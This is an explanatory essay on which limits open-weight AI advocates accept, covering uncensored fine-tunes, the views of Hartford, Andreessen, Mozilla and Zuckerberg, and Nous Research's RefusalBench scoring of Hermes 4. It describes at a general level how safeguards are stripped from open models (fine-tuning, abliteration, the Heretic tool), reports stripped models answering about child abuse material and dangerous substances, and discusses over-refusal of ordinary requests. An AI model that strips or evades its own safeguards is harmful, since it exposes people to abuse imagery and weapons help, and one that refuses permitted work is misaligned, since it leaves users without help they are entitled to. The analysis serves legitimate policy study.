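# Limits that open-weight advocates accept on user control of AI models

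## What users of open models control, and where limits can be set

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that its developer adjusts during training and that the model uses to turn a request into an answer. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on servers it controls, so people can reach Claude only through a website, an app or another company's software. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight language models, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion is an open-weight image generator. Most developers of such models publish the weights without the training data or the training code, and some attach conditions on use, so the common label "open source" is usually wrong.

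Many advocates of open weights hold that people should decide how the models they run behave, but most of these advocates still accept some limits. The usual examples are limits on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which some laws and policies define to include AI-generated images; sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent; and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The disagreement is over where such limits belong and who should set them.

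### What a download changes

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared a model to a helper. He said some companies control how you deal with the helper, while an open-weight model is one that "you just get to take home".

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer keeps their use private because they send nothing to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that the British government commissioned, counts control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights. But the developer also cannot see what anyone asks or cut off a user by closing an account.

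A user who runs a model on a private machine also writes its instructions. An online service usually puts its own standing instructions before whatever the user types, and it may run filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. On a private machine, filters stay only if the user wants them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

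Users can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data. The result is called a fine-tune. Developers have used fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. A LoRA, which costs less to make, is a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour, for instance by teaching an image model a particular face or drawing style. Many users never train anything themselves and instead download what a fine-tune maker has published, usually from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai that hosts models.

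Finally, users can keep an open model even if its developer later wants to withdraw or change it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't recall gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and people were downloading it more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Users who simply like an old model also benefit, since no developer can retire their copy or tighten its rules.

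Supporters also see political benefits in open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights, which it says spread the capacity to build and govern AI beyond a few countries and laboratories. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, presents them as a tool for activists against authoritarian governments. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, while acknowledging that the models carry "real and distinct risks". Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, saying the opposite was at least as likely.

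### Can, will and may

Arguments about limits often fail to distinguish between what a model can do, what it will do, and what a person may do with it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, separates the last from the other two. An acceptable-use policy lists the uses forbidden to users, while a "model behavior policy" shapes how the model behaves. The two can differ, since many developers train their models to be polite but hardly any forbid users from generating rude content.

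Limits within a model can affect what it can do or what it will do. A model that had no anatomical drawings in its training data can't draw bodies well, however willing its user is to experiment. A refusal limits what the model will do. It is a trained habit of declining a kind of request that the model may be able to fulfil. A "may" limit doesn't change the model, so someone who ignores it still gets the output and bears any consequences.

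There are six places where somebody can set a limit. The licence in the table is the terms on which a developer lets others use the weights, and it often includes an acceptable-use policy. A payment processor is a company that handles a site's card payments under the card networks' rules.

| Place | Who sets the limit | What it limits | Can a user with the weights undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | What the model can do | Sometimes, by further training; broad knowledge is harder to restore |
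| Refusals | The developer, then any fine-tune maker | What the model will do | Yes |
| Licence | The developer | What the user may do, by contract | No, but breaches on a private machine are hard to detect |
| Model hub | The company that runs the hub | Which models and LoRAs people can easily find | Copies already downloaded keep working |
| Payment processor | The processor and the card networks | Which hubs and shops can take money | The model keeps working; the payments do not come back |
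| Criminal law | The legislature | What anyone may lawfully make, keep, supply or do | No |

Hubs and payment processors fit the three verbs poorly because they affect which models are easy to get, without changing the model or the user's legal position. For a person who does not train models, that can matter as much as the other limits.

### One illustrator, six limits

Suppose an illustrator wants an image model to help her draw an adult comic. The characters are fictional adults, and the comic is legal where she lives and where she sells it.

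The developer's choice of training data affects her first. A developer worried about abuse may filter the data, removing all sexual images, including lawful ones, so that the model does not learn from them. The model may then draw her scenes badly or not at all. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares three generations of Stable Diffusion and finds that filtering sexual material is strongly associated with less sexual use of the models, although changes in the models' design or in users' preferences may explain part of the association.

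*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can bring a filtered concept back into an open image model, even when the filter has missed nothing. Filtering has worked better in language models, at least for some subjects. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone modifies a model's weights. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent tests that leaving a whole field of science or engineering out of the training data can make a model fairly tamper-resistant, but that leaving out examples of a simple tendency, such as toxic language, does not. Filters also protect only where developers use them. Even for CSAM, where the case for exclusion is least disputed, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes uneven practice across the industry and older unfiltered models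 still in circulation.

In image models, the equivalent of a refusal is often training that keeps certain requests from producing the picture. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes safeguards for the image editor of that name, including automated filtering and training against attempts to get round them, both aimed at CSAM and at intimate images of people who have not consented. Neither category covers the comic, so the illustrator would have trouble only if the safeguards blocked more than their makers intended. This does happen with chatbots, whose users complain of refusals to innocuous requests, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. People can train refusals out of open weights, and thousands of published text models are fine-tunes made to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. A fine-tune made to refuse as little as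 possible is called an uncensored model.

A licence can forbid something that the model is able to do. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in effect since 31 July 2025, prohibits "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence", even for people who run the weights on their own machines. The comic would breach the policy even if it were legal. If the company learns of a violation, it may cut off access to its products and services, but this is a weak deterrent to someone who already has the weights. Klyman noted in 2024 that enforcement of the use restrictions in one well-known family of licences was legally untested, and that few people would be paid to enforce them. He still expected such terms to discourage prohibited uses, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. An illustrator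 with a publisher is probably more exposed than a hobbyist, since a publisher has reason to read the licence.

If she does not train models herself, she will look on a hub for a fine-tune or a LoRA in the style she wants. She then depends not only on the developer but also on what fine-tune makers publish and what the hub allows. Demand for such files is large. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* describes research by Stanford and Indiana University on requests users posted on Civitai. Most were for LoRAs rather than finished images, and more than half sought sexually explicit content. If the hub removes the file before she finds it, she may have to do without. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal by a hosting site as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can look for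 copies elsewhere. Removal is presumably just as much of a barrier to a casual user with a lawful purpose.

Both the hub and the illustrator need to take payments. Civitai's payment processor suspended service around May 2025 because of nonconsensual content on the site. Sellers of drawn adult fiction, a trade much older than image models, have had similar trouble. *Adult Manga Publisher FAKKU Addresses Payment Processor Issues, Investigates Additional Payment Options* (Tai, 2026) reported that FAKKU had lost a long-standing processor without warning. The company blamed a misunderstanding of what manga is and the processor's new AI compliance systems. Manga Planet, another seller, closed its digital platform in March 2026 and gave processors' restrictions as one of its reasons. In September, *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026) reported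 that pixivFANBOX, where fans pay artists directly, had openly named payment processors as the cause of suspensions that affected posts several years old. Such restrictions would not stop the illustrator's model from working, but they would leave her with fewer places to sell her finished comic.

The example assumes that criminal law permits the comic, but the law may still affect the tools she uses. Section 72 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing made or adapted for creating child abuse images. In late August 2026 the official text still marked the section "Prospective", meaning not yet in force. A separate section, *Purported intimate image generators*, concerns people who make or supply tools for producing fake intimate images. Both offences depend on what someone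 made or adapted the tool to do, so a general image model is not the obvious target. A person who built her a LoRA for putting a real actress into the sex scenes would be much closer to committing an offence. Because section 72 also covers possession, it can apply to a file that never leaves a private computer.

### Why any exception, and whose?

Eric Hartford, who makes fine-tuned models, argued in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* that there is no single correct set of values for models to follow, that a model on his own computer should do what he wants, and that users are responsible for what they do with it. Taken literally, this argument allows no exceptions, because the user owns the computer whatever the request.

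One reply is that the user's right to decide covers only the user's own affairs. The illustrator's comic depicts nobody real, but a fake sexual image of a classmate harms someone who had no say in it, even if the user made it on their own computer. This reasoning largely justifies limits on nonconsensual imagery and on abuse images that depict or draw on real children. It applies less easily to mass-casualty weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Most people who ask about pathogens want to treat or study disease. A limit there has to be justified by the damage a very few people could do, and it burdens everyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* credits open weights with decentralising power but also warns that some models, even with safeguards, might enable acute misuse once their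 weights are public.

People disagree about how much a given release adds to that danger. One approach is to count only the marginal risk, the increase over what existing models and other technologies already allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this approach and its weakness, which is that a series of releases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large increase in risk.

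Even people who agree on an exception may disagree about who should define it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, meaning the big AI companies. But companies the illustrator did not elect can still limit her when she uses an open-weight model. A hub could remove the file she needed, and a payment company could cut off her income. A legislature has a better claim to set limits for everyone, but it mostly acts after the fact, against people it can find. Developers can set limits through the training data before any user has been able to object.

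## The 2023 case for uncensored models and the exceptions its supporters make

Hartford wrote *Uncensored Models* in 2023 because people kept asking him how he had made fine-tuned models that rarely refused requests. He first defends making such models, then spends much of the essay explaining how to train them.

Hartford objected first to the source of the refusals. Many small open models of the time had learned to hold a conversation by training on ChatGPT's answers, which included refusals, so they learned to decline similar questions. Someone who downloaded one of these models therefore got OpenAI's judgements about what to answer without being an OpenAI customer. Hartford thought those judgements followed American law and American popular culture, with a liberal and progressive slant. He offered this as an observation and did not measure it.

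### Hartford's reasons

The first of Hartford's four reasons for wanting models without these refusals is that people disagree about values. He writes that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all "deserve their model" because there is no "one true correct alignment". He uses "alignment" to mean the values and limits that a model picks up in training. He adds that even if a correct alignment existed, he would see no reason for it to be OpenAI's.

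Hartford also complains that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. A novelist may need characters who rape, torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*, and many models refuse to help write them. He defends erotic roleplay as a legal use whether or not other people approve of it. He also defends curiosity, because he considers wanting to know how to build a bomb completely different from building one.

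Hartford also argues from ownership. His toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he expects the model on his computer to answer him without arguing. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, and few people think that owning the copier settles whether it should copy them.

The last reason is technical. Hartford argues that if each group is to add its own values to a model, somebody must first supply one that follows instructions and has no such values trained into it. He calls the result "composable alignment". This is awkward for anyone who wants exceptions, because the base model must be available to everyone who might build on it, and nobody who downloads it has to add anything. A limit meant to bind everybody would therefore have to be in the base model's training data or outside the model altogether,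 in a hub's rules or in law.

The base is also less neutral than the word "unaligned" suggests. Hartford removed answers he considered biased as well as refusals, so people who download an uncensored model get its maker's choices in place of OpenAI's. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked how Hartford could recognise bias without substituting his own.

Hartford concedes that OpenAI's alignment is pretty good for general purposes, and says it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular chatbots on public websites to resist controversial and dangerous questions. He thinks spreading instructions for bombs or methamphetamine is not a worthy goal, and that refusals also protect the company that runs the service. He therefore treats a public service differently from a private copy of a model, even when the question is the same. He holds users of a private copy responsible for whatever they do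 with the output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter.

The difference between a public service and a private copy was probably easier to rely on in 2023, when running an uncensored model took some skill. By 2026 it took much less. The head of an AI security company said in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could now strip a model's safeguards. Heretic, the tool Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops for this purpose, needs two lines of instructions and sometimes only a few minutes. If the worry about a public chatbot is that anyone can ask it anything, a model that anyone can download and strip raises much of the same worry.

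Hartford names no subject that a privately run model should refuse. He doesn't discuss child sexual abuse material, and his silence doesn't show whether he would accept a limit on it.

### What other advocates accept in their own words

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that there is "no absolutist free speech position". He argues that every country makes some content illegal, and that virtually every society treats child pornography and incitement to real-world violence as off limits, whether or not the law does. He concludes that any platform that generates content will have some restrictions, but doesn't say whether they belong in the model, in the service around it or somewhere else.

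For other dangers, Andreessen relies on criminal law. He points out that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank, making a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act are already crimes, and that legislators can ban any new bad use someone identifies. He also wants governments and companies to use AI to defend against such crimes. But he wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", which can conflict with his exceptions. Britain's new offence of possessing a tool made for creating child abuse images, for example, would serve one of those exceptions but restrict some open models, and he gives no rule for deciding whether the exception or open source should take priority.

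Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has mostly written about risk in general. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) accepts that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but it does not accept any particular limit. It argues that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

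Elsewhere Mozilla does ask for limits, though in broad terms. When it took part in an AI Insight Forum, Mozilla wrote that binding rules should be part of the response to AI. In *Sign the Petition*, Mozilla Foundation asks for openness "with safeguards to prevent misuse" and for enforceable regulation instead of self-regulation. But in a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla (2024) urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether and how to regulate the publication of open models. One way to reconcile these requests is to regulate what companies do with models and leave the publication of weights mostly unregulated.

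Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes an exception for models that become too capable. On a 2024 podcast, he said that a large change in capability could make open release unsafe (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). In July 2025, he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not specify in either remark which capabilities would count.

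Zuckerberg went into more detail in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wants AI agents to follow each person's goals and values instead of a company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries" that he doesn't list. He is more specific about biological and chemical risk. He thinks developers should keep reducing the risk in their models, while governments should focus on controlling the production and distribution of harmful materials, because he expects physical things to be easier to control than knowledge. By contrast, he wants strong cybersecurity tools in wide use, so that people can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

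Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This review would come before any limit set in the six places described in the previous section. Users can remove refusals only from weights that Meta has published, so they could not get around a decision by the board to withhold a model.

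Weidmann told NPR that AI is an information processing and retrieval system, much like a search engine, and that its use by criminals is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He is working to keep Heretic available in case hubs take down the models people make with it. He said that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structure forever". The report by Michigan Public mentions no category of request that he would exclude, though he may still exclude some. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times test, describes models that answered requests about child sexual abuse and dangerous substances, which are among the usual exceptions, after journalists had used Heretic on them.

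| Advocate | Limit they state | Where they place it |
|---|---|---|
| Hartford, 2023 | Public chatbots should resist dangerous questions | The public service; on a private machine, responsibility falls on the user |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Child pornography and incitement to violence | Platforms that carry or generate content |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Crimes committed with AI, including making bioweapons | Criminal law and AI-assisted defence |
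| Mozilla and co-signatories, 2023 | None specified; they acknowledge that people can abuse open models | They favour public scrutiny over tight proprietary control |
| Mozilla Foundation | Safeguards against misuse, in general | Enforceable regulation |
| Zuckerberg, in Meta's 2026 essay | Unlisted "legal and safety boundaries"; biological and chemical risk | Meta's release decision, the model, and controls on physical materials |
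| Weidmann, to NPR, 2026 | None stated | None stated |

Among Hartford's essay, Andreessen's essay and Zuckerberg's 2026 essay, only Andreessen's mentions sexual material involving children, and none mentions sexual images of real people made without their consent. Someone who trains a model has to define such limits more exactly than an essayist does. Nous Research, for example, scored its permissive Hermes 4 model for refusing requests in three categories.

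### The argument from disagreement

Hartford and Zuckerberg both reason from the fact that people disagree about values. Their argument, which one might call pluralist, goes roughly like this:

1. People hold different values, and no single set suits everyone.
2. A developer who trains refusals into a model applies one set of values to everyone who uses it.
3. Where people disagree about values, nobody has a better claim than the user to decide how the user's model behaves.
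4. So the user should decide.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, because disagreement alone doesn't establish that the user should have the final say. People could settle the disagreement by voting, as they do over taxes, or let the model's builder decide and leave unhappy users to go elsewhere. Hartford justifies user control on the grounds that he owns the computer.

In Meta's 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argues that any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', and that people keep one another in check when they all have strong tools. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, he expects courts would become fairer than they are now. This is persuasive for contests in which both sides can use the same tool, but much less persuasive when someone makes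 a fake sexual image of a classmate, because having the same image generator doesn't protect the victim.

Zuckerberg's conclusion also differs from Hartford's. Meta can run personal agents for people on its own servers and still set the legal and safety limits, so his proposal doesn't require anyone to download weights. As an example of bad alignment, he cites a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school because standardised testing was unethical. Zuckerberg wants companies to impose fewer values of that kind on their users. Hartford is fairly content with OpenAI's alignment on a public service, but wants a different arrangement for models people run at home.

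If the first step means that no values are correct, it undermines the conclusion, because "users should decide" is also a value. Hartford leaves room for a better reading when he asks why the correct alignment, if there is one, should be OpenAI's. On that reading, the dispute is about who has authority over a model, and an advocate can consistently say that users have authority over most of what their models do but not all of it.

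### Grounds for an exception

Anyone who accepts an exception needs a reason for it that doesn't also justify the refusals they object to. The three most natural reasons are harm to people who did not consent, near-universal condemnation, and irreversible harm on a large scale.

Hartford's knife comparison fails for sexual images of real people made without their consent. A knife hurts nobody until someone uses it, but making such an image is already much of the wrong, even before anyone shares it. Bomb instructions are closer to the knife, since they injure nobody until someone acts on them. Lack of consent, the reason the previous section gave for limits on these images, is therefore a strong reason to stop a model from producing them but a weaker reason to stop it from giving bomb instructions.

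A sexual image of a wholly invented child is hard to exclude on grounds of consent, because there may be no particular victim unless the model learned from images of real children or somebody uses the picture to harm one. Advocates who want to exclude it need another reason. Appeals to consent can also justify too many restrictions. Politicians don't consent to satire, and novelists borrow from the lives of people who object. If feeling insulted counts as harm, the same reasoning also justifies the hate speech rules that Andreessen complains about. Advocates can limit the argument to serious wrongs against identifiable people, though they will then disagree about what is serious.

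Andreessen himself appeals to near-universal condemnation, which fits well with the argument that choices should be left to users because people disagree. That argument is weaker where hardly anyone disagrees. This standard covers child sexual abuse material more fully than consent does, since many people would condemn an image of an invented child whether or not it had a victim.

But agreement is strongest about photographs of real children and weaker about borderline cases. FAKKU, the seller of drawn adult fiction in the previous section, blamed the loss of its payment processor partly on a misunderstanding of what manga is. Countries also differ over when angry speech becomes incitement. And people can condemn an act without objecting to content about it. Nearly everyone condemns torture, but few people would ban a book for describing it, which is all Hartford's novelist wants to do. The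 same is true of mass-casualty weapons, since people who are horrified by the poisoning of a city do not usually object to toxicology.

Andreessen's standard is condemnation by "virtually every society", which is stricter than condemnation by a local majority. An advocate who relies on it has to keep it that strict, because reading it as "most people here" would justify many more limits. A conservative majority could then exclude gay romance, and a secular one could exclude a sermon. Hartford had those limits in mind when he wanted each group to have its own model.

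The best reason for limits on mass-casualty weapons is that the harm would be irreversible and large in scale. Accepting this reason doesn't require anyone to condemn biology or to treat an answer as an injury in itself. Even a very small chance of very many deaths may be enough to justify the limits. But this reason doesn't cover a fake image of one classmate, however long she suffers from it, so an advocate who accepts all the usual exceptions needs at least two reasons.

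Meta's 2026 essay contains a serious objection to acting on this ground too early. Zuckerberg notes that bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He recommends humility about how likely such harm is, and says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". That plan is workable for a model on Meta's own servers, because the company can change the model or close accounts. It is much weaker for an open-weight model, which Meta can't recall, because waiting for examples then makes sense only if the first ones are likely to be small. Meta's board review could reduce the problem only by judging the danger before anyone has seen an example.

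This ground also needs some threshold of likelihood, or it can justify almost anything. Andreessen asks people who fear an AI catastrophe what testable hypothesis they have and how they would know they were entering a danger zone. He adds that stopping the spread of AI would take draconian control over everyone's computers. He is mostly disputing the claim that AI will kill everyone on its own initiative, which differs from the risk of a person using a model to make a pathogen. He accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists. Still, it is fair to ask his questions of anyone who would remove a whole subject from a model because of what might happen.

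Advocates can also use the argument from irreversible harm against restrictions. Weidmann fears a permanent imbalance between the powerful and everyone else, and Zuckerberg fears a single superintelligence that nobody can check. If either is right, restricting open models could contribute to irreversible harm on a large scale. The danger from weapons remains, so anyone who argues from irreversible harm has to compare two risks, with little history to help with either.

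### The slippery slope

Andreessen's main objection to exceptions is that they grow. Once a framework for restricting even "egregiously terrible content" exists, he argues, government agencies, activists and other organisations will demand more and more suppression of content they dislike. He calls this "an inevitability". His evidence is the fight over social media moderation, which he says he watched closely. Fortune (2023) observed that he cited no specific example of censorship going too far in AI. His prediction about AI therefore rests on an analogy with social media.

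The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, answered with the Latin maxim *abusus non tollit usum*, which means that the misuse of a thing does not rule out its proper use. Otherwise, Jacobs wrote, "we could have no laws at all". Officials can stretch laws against fraud or assault, and people respond by fighting the overreach. Jacobs also doubted the analogy because he thought the people worried about AI were not the same people who wanted speech codes on social media.

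Andreessen also needs something like Jacobs's reply, because he accepts restrictions on child pornography and incitement and proposes that legislators ban new bad uses of AI as people identify them. His limits can hold only if some frameworks of restriction don't expand without end. In that case the slippery slope is not inevitable, and it is more useful to ask which limits tend to spread.

Whether a limit expands probably depends on who can change it and who would notice. A legislature has to define an offence in public, and defendants can contest its meaning in court. A hub can rewrite its rules much faster, sometimes to satisfy a payment company that its users don't deal with. Limits in training data can be broad from the start. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, justified removing sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 as a way to prevent child abuse material,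 but the removal also included lawful images of adults.

Someone who fears a slippery slope therefore has a reason to prefer narrow criminal laws, even though Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open source. That preference is plausible for fake sexual images, since police can often identify a victim and sometimes a culprit. It is harder to defend for mass-casualty weapons, where a prosecution might begin only after thousands of people had died.

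## Hermes 4: a permissive model scored for refusing in three categories

Hartford explained how to train a model that rarely refuses, but he named nothing that such a model should still refuse on a private machine. Nous Research, a company that fine-tunes and publishes open models, came closer to naming such limits when it released Hermes 4 in August 2025. It advertised these language models as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". It also wrote a test of how often models refuse, which gives credit for refusing in three categories.

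Nous Research wants models that users can align to their own values, according to its download page for *Hermes-4-14B*, the smallest version of Hermes 4. It created a test, RefusalBench, to measure how willing models are to help with things that open and closed models commonly disallow. The three categories in which the test scores models for refusing show more concretely where a permissive developer draws the line than any of the essays in the previous section.

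### How RefusalBench gives credit

In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) sorted the requests that leading models usually refuse into 32 categories and wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them. They gave each model the prompts and had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply was a refusal. The published scores are averages of five runs.

Teknium and colleagues give a model credit for answering in 29 categories and for refusing in three: "minor specific harm", exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. They don't define the first, but it most likely means harm to minors, since slight harm would be a strange thing to single out. If so, it probably includes sexual material about children, the exception that advocates of open models most widely accept.

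If the categories are equal in size, each has about five prompts, and the three exceptions have about 16 in total. A model that refused all 166 prompts would then get credit only for the exceptions and score 9.4, while one that answered them all would score 90.6. To score 100, a model would have to answer every prompt in the 29 ordinary categories and refuse every prompt in the other three.

The exceptions therefore account for less than a tenth of the total score. A developer could ignore them and still, in principle, beat every score in the technical report.

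Each size of Hermes 4 has a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering and one in which it answers at once. The table gives scores for the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, and for some of the models Nous compared it with.

| Model | Weights | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | Open | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | Open | 43.2 |
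| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 24.23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 17.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 17 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 11.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 5.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 4.79 |

Open weights evidently don't make a model permissive before anyone modifies it. OpenAI's open-weight models had the two lowest scores, while Grok 4, which xAI runs on its own servers, had the second highest.

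These scores include some credit for refusals, so they aren't exactly the share of questions a model answered, though people often read them that way. VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* reported that Hermes 4 "answered significantly more questions" than its competitors. A table in genevaquant's *Hermes 4.3 36B*, a user's copy of Nous's description of a later model, has the heading "% of Questions Answered". The misreading probably doesn't change the ranking, because refusals earn credit on only a small part of the test, but a reader who sees only the heading wouldn't know that they earn any.

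### Why gpt-oss-20b scores less than a model that refuses everything

If a model that refused everything would score 9.4, gpt-oss-20b's score of 4.79 is odd. That score equals credit for about eight of the 166 prompts, and the model may have earned some of it by answering ordinary questions.

One explanation is that the categories differ in size. Teknium and colleagues don't report how many prompts each category has. If the three exceptions had only about eight prompts in total, a model that refused everything would score roughly what gpt-oss-20b did.

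The other explanation is that gpt-oss-20b didn't refuse all the prompts in the exceptions, at least by the judge's count. If there were 16 such prompts, it must have lost credit on about half of them or more. It could have lost that credit without doing anything dangerous. If someone says they want to die and the model replies with sympathy and a helpline number, many people would call that a good answer, but a judge that has to choose between "refused" and "did not refuse" might reasonably choose "did not refuse".

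Both explanations may be partly true, and the scores alone can't separate them. The calculation also seems slightly more complicated than a simple count. Five runs of 166 prompts produce 830 verdicts, and no whole number of verdicts comes to 4.79%, since 39 would be 4.70% and 40 would be 4.82%. GPT-5's 11.34 doesn't match a whole number either. Perhaps Nous left out replies that the judge failed to classify. The discrepancy is tiny, but it is a reason not to infer an exact number of prompts from the scores.

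### Does Hermes 4 refuse in the three categories?

The headline score doesn't show this either. If every category counts equally, Hermes 4 would score 57.1 if it refused every prompt in the exceptions and answered about 53% of the others, or if it refused nothing in the exceptions and answered about 63% of the others. The difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing a model for a service that teenagers use. To find out which is closer to the truth, they would have to go through the individual replies, which Nous published alongside the models.

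On either assumption, Hermes 4 refused more than a third of the ordinary prompts. It is more permissive than GPT-5, but it is not uncensored. Running Heretic on it would probably raise its score, even though it would lose all the credit for the exceptions. Nous seems to recognise this, since it claims the record for the later Hermes 4.3 only among "non-abliterated models". Abliteration removes refusals by editing a model's weights directly.

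A count of refusals also puts very different replies in the same category. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, 2026), a separate test from Nous's of the same name, put biology research prompts to 18 leading models. Nine hedged but still helped when the prompt was dual-use, which a yes-or-no measure of refusal can't detect. Nous's judge had to classify such replies as either refusals or non-refusals.

Weidener's test also includes harmless prompts, so it can show whether a model refuses the right things. Its leaderboard, appliedscientific's *RefusalBench*, covers nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Weidener's main measure is the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both score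 zero. On Nous's test, if its categories counted equally, the model that answers everything would score almost ten times as much as the one that refuses everything.

That difference follows from the tests' purposes. Weidener assumes that some requests deserve a refusal and tests how well models identify them, while Nous assumes that most refusals are unwanted, except in three categories.

### Why these three, and not weapons?

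Teknium and colleagues don't explain how they chose the exceptions. Two of the three are easy to justify on the grounds in the previous section. They cover exploitation, trafficking and harm to children, which all have victims who did not consent and which nearly everyone condemns.

Refusals about suicide and self-harm are harder to reconcile with user control, because the person at risk is usually the user. Someone who thinks people should make their own decisions has no obvious reason to want a refusal, and Hartford's argument from ownership would rule one out. A defender of refusal could reply that suicide is irreversible and that a person in crisis may feel differently a week later. This argument is good but paternalistic, which is odd for models that Nous describes as "aligned to you".

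Refusing can also be unkind, since a nurse may need to ask about overdoses and a novelist may need to write about a suicide. The technical report praises Hermes 4 for treating fictional prompts as role-play and staying in character without repeated disclaimers. A model that refuses whenever self-harm comes up can't always do this.

The three exceptions do not include mass-casualty weapons. Nous doesn't name the other 29 categories in its account of the test, but they consist of requests that leading models usually refuse, so weapons are very likely one of them. If so, a model raises its score by answering questions about weapons.

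This does not establish that Hermes 4 can help anyone build a weapon. A prompt about weapons could be fairly mild, and the judge checked for refusals, not whether the instructions would work. Leaving weapons off the list also does not mean Nous believes models should answer every question about them. Nous may have considered most refusals on the subject overcautious, which would be a fair view of many questions about chemistry and disease.

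Even so, models earn credit for caution about self-harm but not about pathogens. An advocate who accepts limits mainly to prevent very large, irreversible harm would reverse this scoring. They could not treat a high score as evidence that a model is suitable for release, and might even count it against the model.

### Credit in the test and rewards in training

Teknium and colleagues describe the three exceptions as "conditional reward inversion", but nothing in the account of the training indicates that Nous rewarded Hermes 4 for refusing in these categories while training it. The phrase could suggest this because a reward in machine learning is usually a score that a program gives a model's attempts during training, then uses to adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

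The technical report presents RefusalBench as part of the evaluation, which is a separate stage from training. The two are easy to confuse because Nous built RefusalBench in Atropos, its software for running this kind of training. The report emphasizes that a program that scores a finished model can also reward one during training.

Hermes 4 learned from examples instead. Nous assembled about five million, mostly by having other models write them. A typical example began as a passage from a web page. A model turned the passage into another kind of document, such as a rap song, and then wrote a task based on that document. Another model answered the task, and a judge model checked the answer for qualities such as coherence, relevance, style and tone. If the answer failed, the system tried again, and discarded the example after too many failures.

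Nous collected further examples by generating many attempts at a task and keeping only those that passed an automatic check. It used about a thousand such checks. The ones it describes in detail cover answer format, instruction following, reasoning problems, structured data and the use of software tools, but not refusals.

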